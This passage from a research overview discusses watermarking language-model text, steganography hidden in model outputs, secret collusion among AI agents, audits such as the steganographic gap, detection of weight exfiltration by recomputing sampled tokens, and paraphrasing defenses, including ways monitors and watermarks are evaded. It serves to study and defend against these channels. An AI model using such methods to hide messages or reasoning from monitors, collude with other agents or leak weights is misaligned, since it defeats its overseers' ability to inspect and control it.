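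Deng and colleagues tested the measure on two open models, OPT-125M (a very small model from 2022) and Qwen3-8B (a larger one from 2025), with six marking rules each. They calculated the measure from unmarked text, then generated text with a bias of δ = 20, strong enough that almost every token came from the favoured set. They judged the damage by perplexity, which is high when the unmarked model assigns a text low probability. Across the 12 pairs of model and rule, the measure correlated with the rise in log perplexity at r = 0.929.

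Part of that figure reflects the difference between the two models, since Qwen had both higher costs and larger increases. The correlation was 0.955 within Qwen and 0.741 within OPT, each from only six rules. Perplexity is also only a rough guide to quality. One rule slightly lowered it on OPT, but that doesn't mean the mark improved the writing.

The mark multiplied perplexity by between 3.6 and 13 on Qwen, but by at most 3.7 on OPT. Qwen was already the more predictable model, with an unmarked perplexity of about 2.1 compared with 8.5 for OPT, which probably explains much of the gap. The effect also depends heavily on where the mark is placed. Deng and colleagues tested another rule that favoured half the vocabulary, with lists that changed with the preceding text. Qwen's perplexity rose to 10.1 when they applied the rule at every step, but was 2.2, almost the same as without a mark, when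 they applied it only at high-entropy positions.

They also trained a small add-on that shifts the model's probabilities towards suitable words within the favoured set. It cut the perplexity of marked text by an average of 46% on OPT but only 5% on Qwen, where two of the six rules did worse with the add-on.

### Marking whole sentences

A sentence can have many acceptable translations, each with few good places to swap a single token. Le, Ritter and Goyal (2026) argue in *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* that token-level marks waste this freedom because they fix each word before the rest of the sentence is written. Token-level marks still have access to all the entropy, since the token entropies, averaged over many sampled texts, add up to the entropy of the whole text. But a scheme that compares finished sentences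 can choose among good ones, while a token-level mark that biases the model's choices may lead it to a bad one.

Earlier sentence-level schemes converted each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning (an embedding), divided the space of possible meanings into green and red regions, and had the model regenerate each sentence until it landed in a green region. This worked for stories and news articles but often failed for translation, because all good translations of a sentence mean nearly the same thing and so tend to fall in the same region. If that region is red, the result is either a bad translation or an unmarked one.

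Le and colleagues' scheme, SeqMark, first samples 50 likely outputs for the prompt and averages their embeddings. It subtracts this average from each candidate's embedding, which removes the shared meaning and leaves the differences. Random planes through the centre then split the good outputs fairly evenly between regions. The model again generates candidates until one lands in a green region, and can now usually find one that is also good.

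The table shows detection as an F1 score out of 100, which is high only if the detector finds most marked texts and rarely flags human-written ones.

| Task | Red-green lists | Best other earlier scheme | SeqMark | Quality score, unmarked and with SeqMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a sentence | 45.7 | 65.9 | 77.1 | 87.4 and 87.1 |
| Summarising an article | 44.9 | 60.4 | 89.7 | 69.0 and 68.5 |
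| Writing short programs | 45.7 | 70.2 | 80.7 | 33.8 and 33.6 |

For code, the quality score is the percentage of programs that pass their tests. Red-green marking more than halved it, to 15.0.

SeqMark's scores for single outputs still imply many false alarms. If the tests used equal numbers of marked and human texts, the detector flagged roughly a quarter of the human ones. That is too many to justify accusing anyone, but a single sentence that is either green or red can't provide much evidence. Longer texts give the detector several sentences to count. On translated paragraphs of eight to ten sentences, it found every marked text at a false-positive rate of 1%, while the red-green detector found 11% of marked texts.

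The detector must also reproduce the 50 sampled outputs, so it needs the model and the original prompt. Someone checking a text found online would rarely have the prompt. Le and colleagues trained a small network to predict the average embedding without sampling, but using it lowered the F1 score for translation from 80 to 71 in a smaller test, and the network still needs the prompt.

### Getting more evidence from the same text

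A detector can also make better use of the entropy a text already has. Meta's TextSeal builds on Gumbel-max. To avoid always giving the same reply, its sampler switches at random between two keys, using the second for 10% of tokens by default. The detector scores the text under both keys and combines the results.

The detector weights each token by its entropy, from 0.1 for the most predictable token to 1 for the least predictable. A predictable token like "Mathematica" adds almost no evidence but as much noise as any other, so counting it less makes the mark easier to detect. Because the detector doesn't have access to the probabilities the original model used, it estimates the entropy by running the text through a second model.

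Sander and colleagues measured the gain from weighting with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, scoring the same marked answers in three ways. Without weighting, about one in 63,000 unmarked texts would score as high as a typical marked answer by chance. Weighting with entropy estimates from a 0.8-billion-parameter model reduced that to one in 1.6 million, and using estimates from the original model reduced it to one in 160 million.

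TextSeal can also find a marked passage inside a longer document by scoring many overlapping stretches and correcting for the number tested. It detected a 400-token passage in a 12,000-token document, whereas a test on the whole text stopped working when documents reached about 4,000 tokens. Splitting the passage into five pieces of about 80 tokens each made detection much weaker.

In a comparison of 6,000 pairs of answers in five languages, raters had no overall preference in 79% of cases. They preferred the marked answer 643 times and the unmarked one 620 times. The detector recognised 63% of the marked answers at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On coding tests, average scores were about two points lower with the mark, but this difference was no larger than the variation from changing seeds or keys. Many of the failed programs were just missing a line that loads a library.

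### Noticing when a model has learned from another

To test whether a mark survives distillation, Sander and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model write marked solutions to mathematical problems. They kept the correct ones, between 2,000 and 2,400 for each type of mark, and trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the student, on them. Then they fed the same solutions to the student and recorded which token it gave the highest probability at each point. A student that had learned the mark should favour tokens to which the key gives high numbers.

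All three marks tested (Gumbel-max, SynthID-Text and TextSeal) showed up clearly. For TextSeal, the probability of a pattern this strong arising by chance was about 10⁻⁸⁴, or 10⁻¹¹⁰ with entropy weighting. These probabilities are far smaller than for any single text because the test pools more than a million tokens. Marking the solutions with TextSeal didn't make them less useful for training. The student's score on a test of school mathematics rose from 64.5% to 79.9% after training on TextSeal-marked solutions, and to 75.5% after training on unmarked ones.

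The conditions favoured detection. The student trained only on marked solutions, and the researchers had those solutions and could see the student's top prediction at every position. A developer who suspects a competitor may be able to see only the text the competitor's model produces, and the competitor may have mixed the marked text with much other text.

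## The case for closing it as a hidden channel

A watermark hides information in a text, but the company that adds it tells people it is there. Someone with other motives could use the same freedom in wording to send a secret message. A customer who doesn't mind whether a reply uses "shop" or "store" has no reason to check which word it uses. Any choice between equally good outputs is therefore a possible leak for anyone who has to keep secrets inside a company, or who supervises a model by reading what it writes.

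### The prisoners' problem

In *Provably Secure Steganography*, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn date the scientific study of steganography to 1983, when Gustavus Simmons posed the prisoners' problem. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but they can communicate only through letters that a warden reads. Encryption alone doesn't help, because the warden stops any letter he can't understand. They have to hide that they are exchanging secrets at all.

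With language models, the warden is whoever monitors the outputs. The sender could be an intruder who has taken over a company's servers, or the model itself. The recipient could be an ordinary-looking customer, another model, or the same model reading its own notes later.

### When nobody can detect a hidden message

The warden has to decide whether a letter contains a hidden message. In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed measuring the security of a hiding method by the KL divergence between the distribution of ordinary text, P, and the distribution of text that carries messages, Q. If the divergence is zero, the method is perfectly secure, meaning that no test can do better than guessing, however much computing power the warden has.

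*Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) gives an example of an older hiding method that a reader could detect. After "Escherichia", a language model gives "coli" a probability of 99.5%, but the method distorts the probabilities so much that "coli" appears only half the time. The KL divergence at this one word is 0.95 bits, and a biologist would notice the rare species without doing any statistics.

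Computational security, which Hopper and colleagues introduced in 2002, is a weaker requirement. It covers only detectors that run in a practical amount of time. If A is such a detector, and A = 1 means that it flags a text, the method is secure when every A satisfies

|Pr[A(text with a message) = 1] − Pr[A(ordinary text) = 1]| < negl(λ)

Here λ is the length of the secret key, and negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/λ as the key gets longer. Hopper and colleagues proved that such methods exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on these functions. In the journal version, Hopper, von Ahn and Langford add that one-way functions are necessary, as is the ability to draw samples of ordinary text. Anyone running a language model can draw such samples.

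Encryption makes a message look like a series of coin tosses to anyone without the key. A sampler uses random numbers to choose tokens, and the source of those numbers doesn't affect the text's statistics. An encrypted message can therefore replace them while every token keeps its usual probability. A warden who only reads the text can't reliably detect such a message unless the cryptography fails.

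"Ordinary text" here means the model's ordinary text. If the warden expects handwritten letters in a prisoner's own style, polished paragraphs from a language model will look suspicious even if the hidden message adds no further distortion. An AI company's monitors cannot use this clue, because they expect the text to come from a model.

### How close existing methods come to the limit

Entropy utilisation, the number of hidden bits per token divided by the entropy per token, measures how close a method comes to the entropy limit described earlier. Yan and Murawaki compared several methods on GPT-2, using 1,000 texts for each. Earlier methods with zero KL divergence reached between 39% and 97%. Their own method, which adapts a data-compression technique called range coding, reached 99.98%. It carried 5.93 bits per token, so a 128-bit message needed about 22 tokens. Utilisation stayed close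 to 100% for messages of up to 8,192 bits, although Yan and Murawaki haven't rigorously proved that it always will.

Human readers could not reliably tell which texts contained hidden messages. For each of three models, three people judged 250 texts with messages and 250 without, and they were right between 47% and 51% of the time.

The researchers used GPT-2, an unpredictable model, and let it choose from its whole vocabulary. The same method would hide less information in text from a more predictable model. To read the message, the recipient also needs the same model, the same opening text, the key and the length of the message.

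These methods can carry much more information than a watermark partly because they assume nobody changes the text. According to Rinberg and colleagues, even the highest-capacity watermarks that aim to survive editing carry only about 1 bit per block of text, and each block needs roughly 128 bits of entropy. A hidden message that uses nearly all the entropy has little left for repairing damage, which is one reason to consider paraphrasing as a defence.

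### Collusion between models

Models that work together could also use such a channel. Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, define secret collusion as coordination that breaks the system designer's rules and that the agents hide in innocent-looking messages. Trading agents, for example, could fix prices while their messages appear to discuss something else.

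This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. Motwani and colleagues consider agents that have a main goal, such as profit, and lose points when a monitor catches them breaking a rule. Suppose an agent earns 10 points by trading honestly and 15 by colluding, and loses 20 if it is caught. Open collusion, which the monitor catches, then scores −5, while secret collusion scores 15. Training that rewards the highest score would favour secret collusion, if the agents are capable of it. Motwani and colleagues found limited but growing steganographic abilities in the models of the time. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) still describes current models' abilities as nascent.

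### Judging a message by its effects

A warden can also watch what the prisoners do. If one of them reads a letter about the weather and then walks straight to the only unlocked door, the letter probably contained a hidden message. Anwar and colleagues turn this idea into a measure called the steganographic gap.

An auditor gives the same message to the suspected receiver and to a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Both attempt the same task, with and without the message. For each of them, the usable information is

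I = best average score with the message − best average score without it

and the steganographic gap is the receiver's I minus the sentinel's. Suppose both answer 40% of questions correctly without the message. With it, the receiver gets 90% right and the sentinel 50%. The message is worth 50 percentage points to the receiver and 10 to the sentinel, so the gap is 40 points. Dividing by the receiver's gain gives a normalised gap of 0.8, which means that the sentinel can't use 80% of the help that the message gives the receiver.

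Older detection methods compare a suspicious text with a sample of innocent ones. This doesn't work well for the reasoning that many models write down before they answer. Developers read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but to collect an innocent sample, they would already have to know which reasoning hides something, and normal reasoning varies from model to model. The steganographic gap needs no such sample, because the receiver and the sentinel read the same text and the sentinel's score serves as the baseline. It can even reveal a perfectly secure message, since it depends on what the receiver does with the text and not on how the text looks.

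To test the measure, Anwar and colleagues trained models to hide information. One model learned to track a series of coin flips in code words. Its normalised gap was 0.92 against a sentinel that knew none of the code words, 0.29 against one that knew half of them, and about zero against a copy of itself. Another model learned to convey a loan decision through the tone of a summary. An untrained model could read the tone just as well, with both predicting 88% of the decisions correctly, so there was no positive gap and, by this definition, no steganography.

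The gap measures how useful a message is, not how many bits it has, so a single bit can produce a large gap if it settles an important decision, and a long message produces none if it doesn't help with the auditor's task. The auditor therefore has to guess what the message is for. Anwar and colleagues scrambled the words in a model's reasoning but left the numbers readable. The gap was close to zero when the task was to find the answer to the problem, and large when the task was to notice remarks about being tested.

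A positive gap may only mean that the sentinel is less capable than the receiver, so Anwar and colleagues recommend trying several sentinels. The most advanced one isn't always the best. When the receiver was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 trained to write in cipher, sentinels based on GPT-4.1 showed a smaller gap than those based on the newer GPT-5, perhaps because related models share some tendencies. The method also fails if the receiver deliberately does badly on the task, or if it acts on the message only after the audit has ended.

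### Recomputing a reply from its seed

An intruder who takes over a company's server may try to steal the model by hiding pieces of its weights (the numbers that make up the model) in ordinary replies. The company can't block all outgoing text, because the server has to send replies to customers. Rinberg and colleagues propose removing the model's freedom to choose among equally good replies, which the intruder needs to hide the weights.

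If nobody knows which token the sampler should have picked, an intruder can substitute another plausible one without anyone noticing. But if the company records the seed, only one token should be correct at each position, which leaves almost no room for a hidden message. Customers can still get varied replies, because each request can have its own seed.

In the proposed system, a gateway between the server and the outside world records every prompt, reply and seed. A separate, trusted server takes a random sample of these records and runs the same model on them. It reads each prompt and recorded reply in one pass and computes the model's probabilities at every position, given the tokens the first server sent. It does this rather than generate the reply again because a single different token would change everything that follows. For short texts, reading also uses the hardware three to five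 times more efficiently than generating. The trusted server then repeats the Gumbel-max draw with the recorded seed to check which token should have been chosen.

In the earlier example of Gumbel-max sampling, "store" beat "shop" by 0.64 to −0.41. If the server sent "shop" anyway, rounding is an unlikely explanation because the gap is so wide. But if the scores were 0.641 and 0.640, rounding could have changed the winner. The checker would then have to accept either word, and the intruder could leak 1 bit through the choice between them. If the checker would accept n tokens at a position, the server can leak at most log₂ n bits there. The sum of these amounts over all positions is a limit on the total leak that holds for any hiding method.

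Only about 2% of positions in the experiments had more than one plausible token. This share depends heavily on how a company runs its servers. Rinberg and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini for 1,000 replies to one prompt, using the same seed each time, and drew a tree of the different continuations. About 5% of the points in the tree had more than one branch. For a small Llama model on their own equipment, the figure was 0.2%.

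The checker sometimes misjudges which tokens rounding could explain. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, it gave the worst possible rating to about 0.1% of correctly sampled tokens. Rinberg and colleagues therefore added a second test, based on how highly the model ranks a token before the noise is added. A token that fails the first test but is among the model's top eight is classed as suspicious, and can carry at most 3 bits. A token that fails both tests is classed as dangerous.

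In tests on replies to 500 prompts from real conversations, the system reduced what a compromised server running Qwen3-30B-A3B could leak to under 0.5%, slowing theft by a factor of more than 200. An intruder who could otherwise have copied a 1-terabyte model in a day would need over 200 days. By then the company might have found the intruder or replaced the model with a better one.

That factor probably overstates the gain against a careful thief. Rinberg and colleagues put the capacity without any check at about 16 bits per token, which assumes a free choice from the whole vocabulary. If that is the baseline, 0.5% is 0.08 bits per token. But simpler filters would catch the gibberish that a free choice produces. A thief who has to write plausible text from a model with 1 bit of entropy per token can send at most 1 bit per token without the check, so the guaranteed slowdown is only about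 12 times.

Rinberg and colleagues give the false-positive rate as below 10⁻² (1%) in the abstract, but as 10⁻²% (0.01%) in their list of contributions. The lower figure is probably right, because their plots show the rate in percent. The difference matters because the rate is per token. If false alarms are independent, a 500-token reply has a 5% chance of at least one at the lower rate and more than a 99% chance at the higher rate.

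The protection also depends on the intruder having no control over the records, the trusted server, the seeds or the choice of which replies to check. An intruder who could choose the seeds would have a new hidden channel, and one who could predict the checks would leak data only in unchecked replies. If the checks are truly random, they need to cover only a small part of the traffic. When 1% of replies contain stolen data, a sample of about 460 replies has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

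### Combining evidence from many replies

Rinberg and colleagues left open how a company should combine the results for single tokens into a decision to raise the alarm. In October 2026, a follow-up paper, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), tested the rule of raising the alarm at the first dangerous token. On four open models, this rule gave a false alarm in 98% to 100% of innocent streams of 250 replies. This would be expected even at a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per token, because the 250 innocent replies from Qwen3-30B-A3B contained about 70,000 tokens, which would give seven false alarms on average.

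Their own method checks whether each whole reply contains a mismatch at a place where the leading tokens weren't nearly tied, since rounding seldom causes such mismatches. The company first measures how often replies contain one in traffic it trusts.

Suppose that such a mismatch occurs in 10% of innocent replies. The score for evidence against the server starts at 1. The method might multiply it by 2.8 after each reply with a mismatch and by 0.8 after each reply without one. For innocent traffic, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with 1 coin and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever holding 200. Raising the alarm at 200 therefore limits the risk of a false alarm to 0.5%. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for errors in the initial measurement, which brings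 the limit to 1% for as long as the monitor runs. The real method averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of "nearly tied", and adjusts the multipliers based on earlier replies.

The 1% guarantee holds only while the prompts and servers remain similar to those in the trusted period. They remained similar in the tests, and the method gave no false alarms in 1,000 streams per model, all resampled from the same 250 innocent replies. It caught every simulated intruder who couldn't see the seed, typically within 6 to 14 replies, while the rule based on dangerous tokens caught none of them.

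An intruder who knows the seed can make a leak look more like rounding error. On Qwen3-32B, the method still caught every leak of 0.026 bits per token within 250 replies, but on Qwen3-30B-A3B it caught none, even at 0.030 bits. Even without a leak, Qwen3-30B-A3B's replies had three times as many mismatched tokens (1.65%, compared with 0.55%), which made leaks harder to detect. At 0.03 bits per token, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 260 trillion tokens. Small secrets remain at risk, because a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500.

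Recomputing a reply checks the server and its sampler, but not the model. If training has taught a model to put a message into its wording, the trusted server, running the same model, gets the same probabilities and finds that every token matches. Rinberg and colleagues explicitly exclude this case. For the same reason, their check can't stop a model from unintentionally passing on traits through text it wrote normally. A company worried about what the model has learned to write would have to test what the text enables a receiver to do, or change the wording before anyone receives it.

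## The case for rewriting outputs before they are used

In the paraphrase defense, a second model rewords every output before anyone receives it. This defense doesn't depend on how a hidden message got into the text, so it can work against both an intruder who has altered the sampler and a model that has learned to hide messages.

A sender can use the 16 shop replies to convey 4 bits, for example by writing "The store closes at 6 on Saturdays, but remains open till 8 on weekdays". The paraphraser keeps the closing times but makes each of the four word choices by coin toss, so it might send "The shop shuts at 6 on Saturdays, but stays open till 8 on weekdays". The recipient looks up the number of that reply and gets a random message, while the customer still learns when the shop closes.

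### When rewriting removes everything

The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how much of a hidden message can survive paraphrasing. If the paraphraser works only from the text, its rewrite can't reveal more about the message than the original text did. The rewrite also can't reveal more about the message than it reveals about the original text. Both limits hold for every decoding method, even if the recipient has a secret key.

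Rewriting is therefore guaranteed to remove the message if the message affected only the wording and the new wording doesn't depend on the old. Changing many words doesn't guarantee removal. Suppose a paraphraser always swaps "shop" and "store", and does the same with the other three pairs. All four words change, but a recipient who knows the rule can reverse it and read all 4 bits. A paraphraser that keeps each word half the time and picks randomly from the pair the other half ends up with the original word 75% of the time. This lets through about 0.19 bits per word, or about 0.75 bits in total.

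A paraphraser that always writes "shop", "closes", "stays" and "until" removes the whole message just as well as one that chooses at random, but every customer then gets the same reply.

A language model rewriting a text reads the old wording as it writes, so the new wording usually still depends partly on the old. One program could instead extract the facts (Saturdays 6, weekdays 8) and another could write a reply from those alone. This is easy for opening hours but hard for an essay, which doesn't reduce to a short list of facts.

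### How much gets through in practice

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, made the first measurement of how much hidden information survives rewriting. They hid random messages in answers to 256 general instructions from the AlpacaEval test and to 254 mathematics questions. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrote each answer, and they then used a decoder to try to recover the message. They estimated the number of surviving bits from how often the whole message survived. For example, a 30-bit message that survives 5% of the time counts as about 1.2 bits.

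They tried two kinds of rewriting. In the plain version, they told GPT-3.5 to keep the meaning. In the context-aware version, they also showed it the question and told it to keep only what helped answer the question, so an irrelevant remark should disappear instead of being reworded.

In nearly all cases, less than 2 bits per answer survived, or roughly 3 bits per kilobyte of text. By comparison, a small Llama model's answers averaged 783 bits of entropy for the general instructions and 521 for the mathematics questions. At 2 bits per answer, an intruder would need 4 trillion answers to steal a 1-terabyte model, but only 128 to steal a 256-bit encryption key.

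These figures apply only to the hiding methods that Roger and Greenblatt built. They made the methods as strong as they could, using programs more elaborate than the models of the time were likely to manage alone, but they acknowledge that future models might find better methods.

In most of the tests, the paraphraser was weaker than the model whose text it rewrote, because a paraphraser that can read a hidden message might pass it on. Using GPT-3.5 to rewrite GPT-4's answers also added only about 5% to the cost. But Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that a weak paraphraser may miss important things, while a copy of the suspected model might cooperate with it.

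Later studies found that the effect depends on how a company uses the paraphraser. In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) tested 104 replies from two small open models with messages hidden in their choice of synonyms. Rewriting every reply prevented the recipient from recovering 103 of the messages in full. Rewriting only the replies flagged by a detector stopped just one message when the detector was set to flag about 1% of innocent replies. A more sensitive setting stopped 72 messages, but 35 of 104 innocent replies were also rewritten.

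The messages in this test were only one to four bits long, so a recipient who guessed would have got more than one of them right. The result shows that rewriting broke the intended decoding method, but it does not rule out that some information survived. Randomised rewriting, which preserved the message in 10 of 312 rewrites, did no better than a paraphraser that always gave the same output for the same input.

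Rewriting can also leave a hidden channel working. In *Despite Instructions* (2026), AI agents that had learned to coordinate through hidden signals made 158 correct decisions out of 160. Rewriting their messages cut this to 72.

A paraphraser can also expose a message instead of deleting it. Anwar and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to rewrite the reasoning in which another model tracked coin flips in code words. They rewarded the paraphraser when the steganographic gap was small and penalized it when the receiver's answer changed. It nearly closed the gap by making the reasoning more useful to the sentinel, while the receiver could still use it. A paraphraser trained only to preserve the answers didn't achieve this.

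### What rewriting does to the content

On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a GPT-4 judge prefers a model's answers to reference answers, rewriting lowered the scores of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers by 8%. The loss was much smaller in mathematics, where GPT-3.5's rewrites of GPT-4's solutions kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5. These rewrites also scored higher than new solutions that GPT-3.5 wrote with GPT-4's final answer as a hint.

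A rewrite can sound fine and still be wrong. In *Despite Instructions*, 45 of the 160 rewrites described logs as under active review when, in the original, they were only available or awaiting review. Someone acting on the rewrite would believe a colleague was already looking at them.

Automatic similarity scores do a poor job of catching such errors. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) tested models' written reasoning in several languages, using a paraphraser instructed to preserve the exact meaning above all else. The paraphrases' median similarity to the original was only 0.68 to 0.82, depending on the language. Versions with deliberately inserted mistakes scored at least 0.99 because they left almost all the text unchanged.

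Averages can also understate the damage when they include replies that were never rewritten. In part of Dimgba and Williams's study, innocent replies had an average similarity of 0.987 to the originals after the defense had run, but two-thirds of them hadn't been flagged and were unchanged. Among those the paraphraser rewrote, the average was 0.96 and the lowest score was about 0.90.

Rewriting a model's reasoning can make the model less accurate. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that paraphrasing tends to remove expressions of doubt, which often prompt a model to go back and correct a mistake.

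A drop in performance after paraphrasing doesn't prove that the wording carried a hidden message. To try to avoid this problem, Anthropic tests for hidden reasoning by training one copy of a base model on a newer model's reasoning and another copy on a paraphrased version. If the original wording contained useful hidden content, the first copy should do better. Sheffield and colleagues report that the two copies did about equally well in the test for Claude Mythos.

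Anwar and colleagues argue that either result of this test is hard to interpret. The two copies would perform alike if the paraphraser preserved the hidden content or if the base model failed to learn the code. A difference in performance might simply mean that the paraphraser dropped a legitimate step.

If a company rewrites a model's reasoning only occasionally, the model can work something out in coded language and then state the result in plain words, which the paraphraser will keep. Frequent rewriting leaves less room for this, but it takes a lot of computation because models store intermediate calculations for text they have already read and must redo them whenever the text changes. Sheffield and colleagues therefore suggest reserving the method for important security uses or spot checks.

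### Choices that survive a change of words

The main objection to the paraphrase defense is that a message can be encoded in a text's meaning. If someone asks for a colour of the rainbow, a faithful paraphraser can turn "Red is one" into "One of them is red", but it won't change the colour. If the sender chose one of the seven colours to convey a message, the paraphrase preserves all 2.8 bits. The data-processing inequality allows this, because the rewrite still reveals which colour the original named.

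Longer answers contain many such choices, including which example to give and which point to make first. Roger and Greenblatt note that a weak paraphraser may understand an example but be unable to come up with another that works. In code, it may not know whether two steps can safely change places. More generally, Zhou and May (2026) found in *Conceptual Steganography* that choices above the level of wording often survive ordinary rewriting, although a paraphraser that knows which kind of choice to target can remove much of the information they carry.

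One response is to limit the original model's choices. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising it for using an unusual example when a standard one would do, such as the first on the relevant Wikipedia page. Sheffield and colleagues consider a stronger paraphraser that could replace an unexplained 20-digit number with a different random one. Both measures require someone to decide which content is interchangeable, and a wrong decision can change an answer that matters. The paraphraser's own choices may also introduce its habits into the text.

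### Rewriting also removes watermarks

Paraphrasing can disrupt a watermark as well as a hidden message. In most token-level watermarks, the key's effect on a word also depends on the few words before it. If a watermark uses the previous four words and a paraphraser has an 80% chance of keeping each word, a word and its four predecessors all survive only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the time. The other words give the detector little more evidence than unmarked text would. A long passage may still contain enough evidence to detect the watermark, since the detector can add up many weak traces.

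*Beyond Semantic Narrowing* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares marks before and after rewriting with DIPPER, a paraphrasing model. The table gives the percentage of marked news-style texts that the detector found at a false-positive rate of 1%. The first two marks act on tokens and the last three on the meaning of sentences.

| Mark | Mistral-7B, original | Mistral-7B, rewritten | Qwen2.5-7B, original | Qwen2.5-7B, rewritten |
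|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-green lists | 100 | 43 | 99 | 6 |
| SynthID-Text | 100 | 35 | 99 | 3 |
| SemStamp | 82 | 76 | 85 | 74 |
| PMark | 99 | 75 | 99 | 91 |
| HammingMark | 98 | 93 | 98 | 94 |

Rewriting left the token-level marks almost undetectable on Qwen. OpenAI's mark also fades when the wording changes. A company that rewrites its outputs to remove hidden messages will therefore also weaken its own watermark, unless it adds the watermark after rewriting.

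### Placing the mark in the meaning

Semantic watermarks address this problem by using choices that a paraphraser tries to preserve. Some use the green and red regions of meaning described earlier. A good paraphrase means nearly the same thing as the original, so it usually falls in the same region and the watermark survives. Hidden messages can survive rewriting for the same reason.

Sun and colleagues designed HammingMark, the last mark in the table. It turns each sentence's embedding into eight bits by checking which side of each of eight random planes the embedding lies on. The model generates candidates for the next sentence until one matches the previous sentence in at least six of the eight bits. The detector converts the sentences of a text in the same way and counts the matches. Rewriting may flip a few bits, but most stay the same.

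Neighbouring sentences tend to be about similar things, so 58% of an unmarked model's sentences pass this test. The model therefore needs only 2.2 candidates per sentence on average, compared with 99 for SemStamp. But each sentence that passes provides only about 0.8 bits of evidence (log₂(1/0.58)), so limiting false alarms to one in a million would take about 25 such sentences.

The false-alarm rate also depends on the kind of text. When the planes are random, two sentences whose embeddings have a similarity of 0.5 pass about 47% of the time, and two with a similarity of 0.9 pass about 90% of the time. Repetitive human text, such as a list of product descriptions, could therefore look marked under most choices of planes. Sun and colleagues set the detector's threshold using samples of unmarked text, so the 1% rate holds only for text like those samples.

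HammingMark also did well on more constrained tasks. In summaries of several news articles, its detector found 91% of the marked texts, compared with 21% for red-green lists and 8% for SynthID-Text. All these figures come from the team that built HammingMark. A watermark that survives one paraphraser may not survive another. SemStamp did well against DIPPER, but in a separate test with another rewriting method, its detection rate fell to 32% on Mistral and 24% on Qwen.

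### Whether any mark can resist removal

An attacker can remove a watermark by changing the text's meaning as well as its wording. Someone who wants to submit a watermarked essay as their own work needs only a different essay that would get the same grade. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) uses this to argue that strong watermarks are impossible. A strong watermark is one that no attacker with realistic computing power can erase without making the text much worse.

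In each step of their attack, a weak, unmarked model replaces a short stretch of the text, and a judge checks whether the result answers the prompt at least as well as before. The attacker keeps the change if it does and undoes it if it doesn't, then repeats the process many times.

The proof assumes that the attacker can judge quality. It also assumes that a random change has a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and that a series of quality-preserving changes can lead from any good answer to any other in a practical amount of time. Under these assumptions, the final text hardly depends on the starting text, and so hardly depends on the key. The detector then flags it about as rarely as it flags unmarked text.

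For the shop reply, each step could pick one of the four wordings at random and redraw it with a coin toss. A single step leaves most of the original choices in place, but after 20 steps the chance that any of the four has never been redrawn is at most 1.3%. The new wording is then almost independent of the old one, as complete removal requires.

Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on three marks in news-style text from Llama 2. The score of a red-green mark fell from 6.2 to 1.6 standard deviations above the level of unmarked text, which put it just below the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate. The scores of the other two marks also fell below that threshold. When GPT-4 compared successfully altered texts with the marked originals, it preferred the originals only slightly, with average scores between −0.09 and −0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1.

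They also offer a thought experiment to show why more capable models might help the attacker. A hash function assigns every text a number that looks random. If a prompt has N good answers, the attacker can also require the answer's hash to be in the lowest 1/N of the range. On average, one good answer meets this requirement. A model capable of finding it would have to write that answer whatever the key, so it would have no freedom left for a mark.

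The theorem also holds in the case this prompt suggests, where only one good answer exists. The slack is then zero, so a model that answers well writes the same text under every key, and the text can't carry a mark. An attacker can't replace the answer with another good one, but there is no mark to remove. Zhang and colleagues make this point about a prompt that asks for the solution to a set of equations in a fixed format.

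The objection is stronger for prompts that allow many good answers but make it hard to move between them. Suppose the hash condition leaves a million good answers, scattered so widely that changing a few words almost always breaks the condition. If the model chooses evenly among them, its choice has 19.9 bits of entropy, the minimum for a reliable mark with one false alarm in a million. An attacker who can make only small changes is stuck with the marked answer, and may be unable to find another good one unaided. Such a prompt violates the theorem's second assumption, so it doesn't contradict the theorem, but it shows that the theorem doesn't cover every prompt.

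Zhang and colleagues reply that a watermark also needs a large set of good answers to choose from, so they expect their assumption to hold wherever marking is possible. But the scattered answers show that there can be many good answers without a path between them. An ordinary essay or news story, though, can usually be changed in many small ways and stay just as good. Even there, Zhang and colleagues see a use for weaker marks, which could trace text that people copy unchanged, help developers keep generated text out of training data, and make cheating less convenient.

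## The case for leaving the choice random

A developer can also let ordinary random numbers choose among equally good outputs, so that people who ask the same question get different answers. A customer who wants to know when a shop closes gains nothing from this. Variety matters more when many people ask for ideas, or when one person asks for many answers because they need the whole range.

Random numbers provide variety only if the model gives several answers a reasonable probability. If it gives one of the 16 shop replies a probability of 95%, using a new seed for every customer changes the reply only one time in 20. Researchers call it mode collapse when a trained model concentrates on a few of many acceptable outputs. Training sets these probabilities, so the case for variety is largely about training.

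### When many people get the same idea

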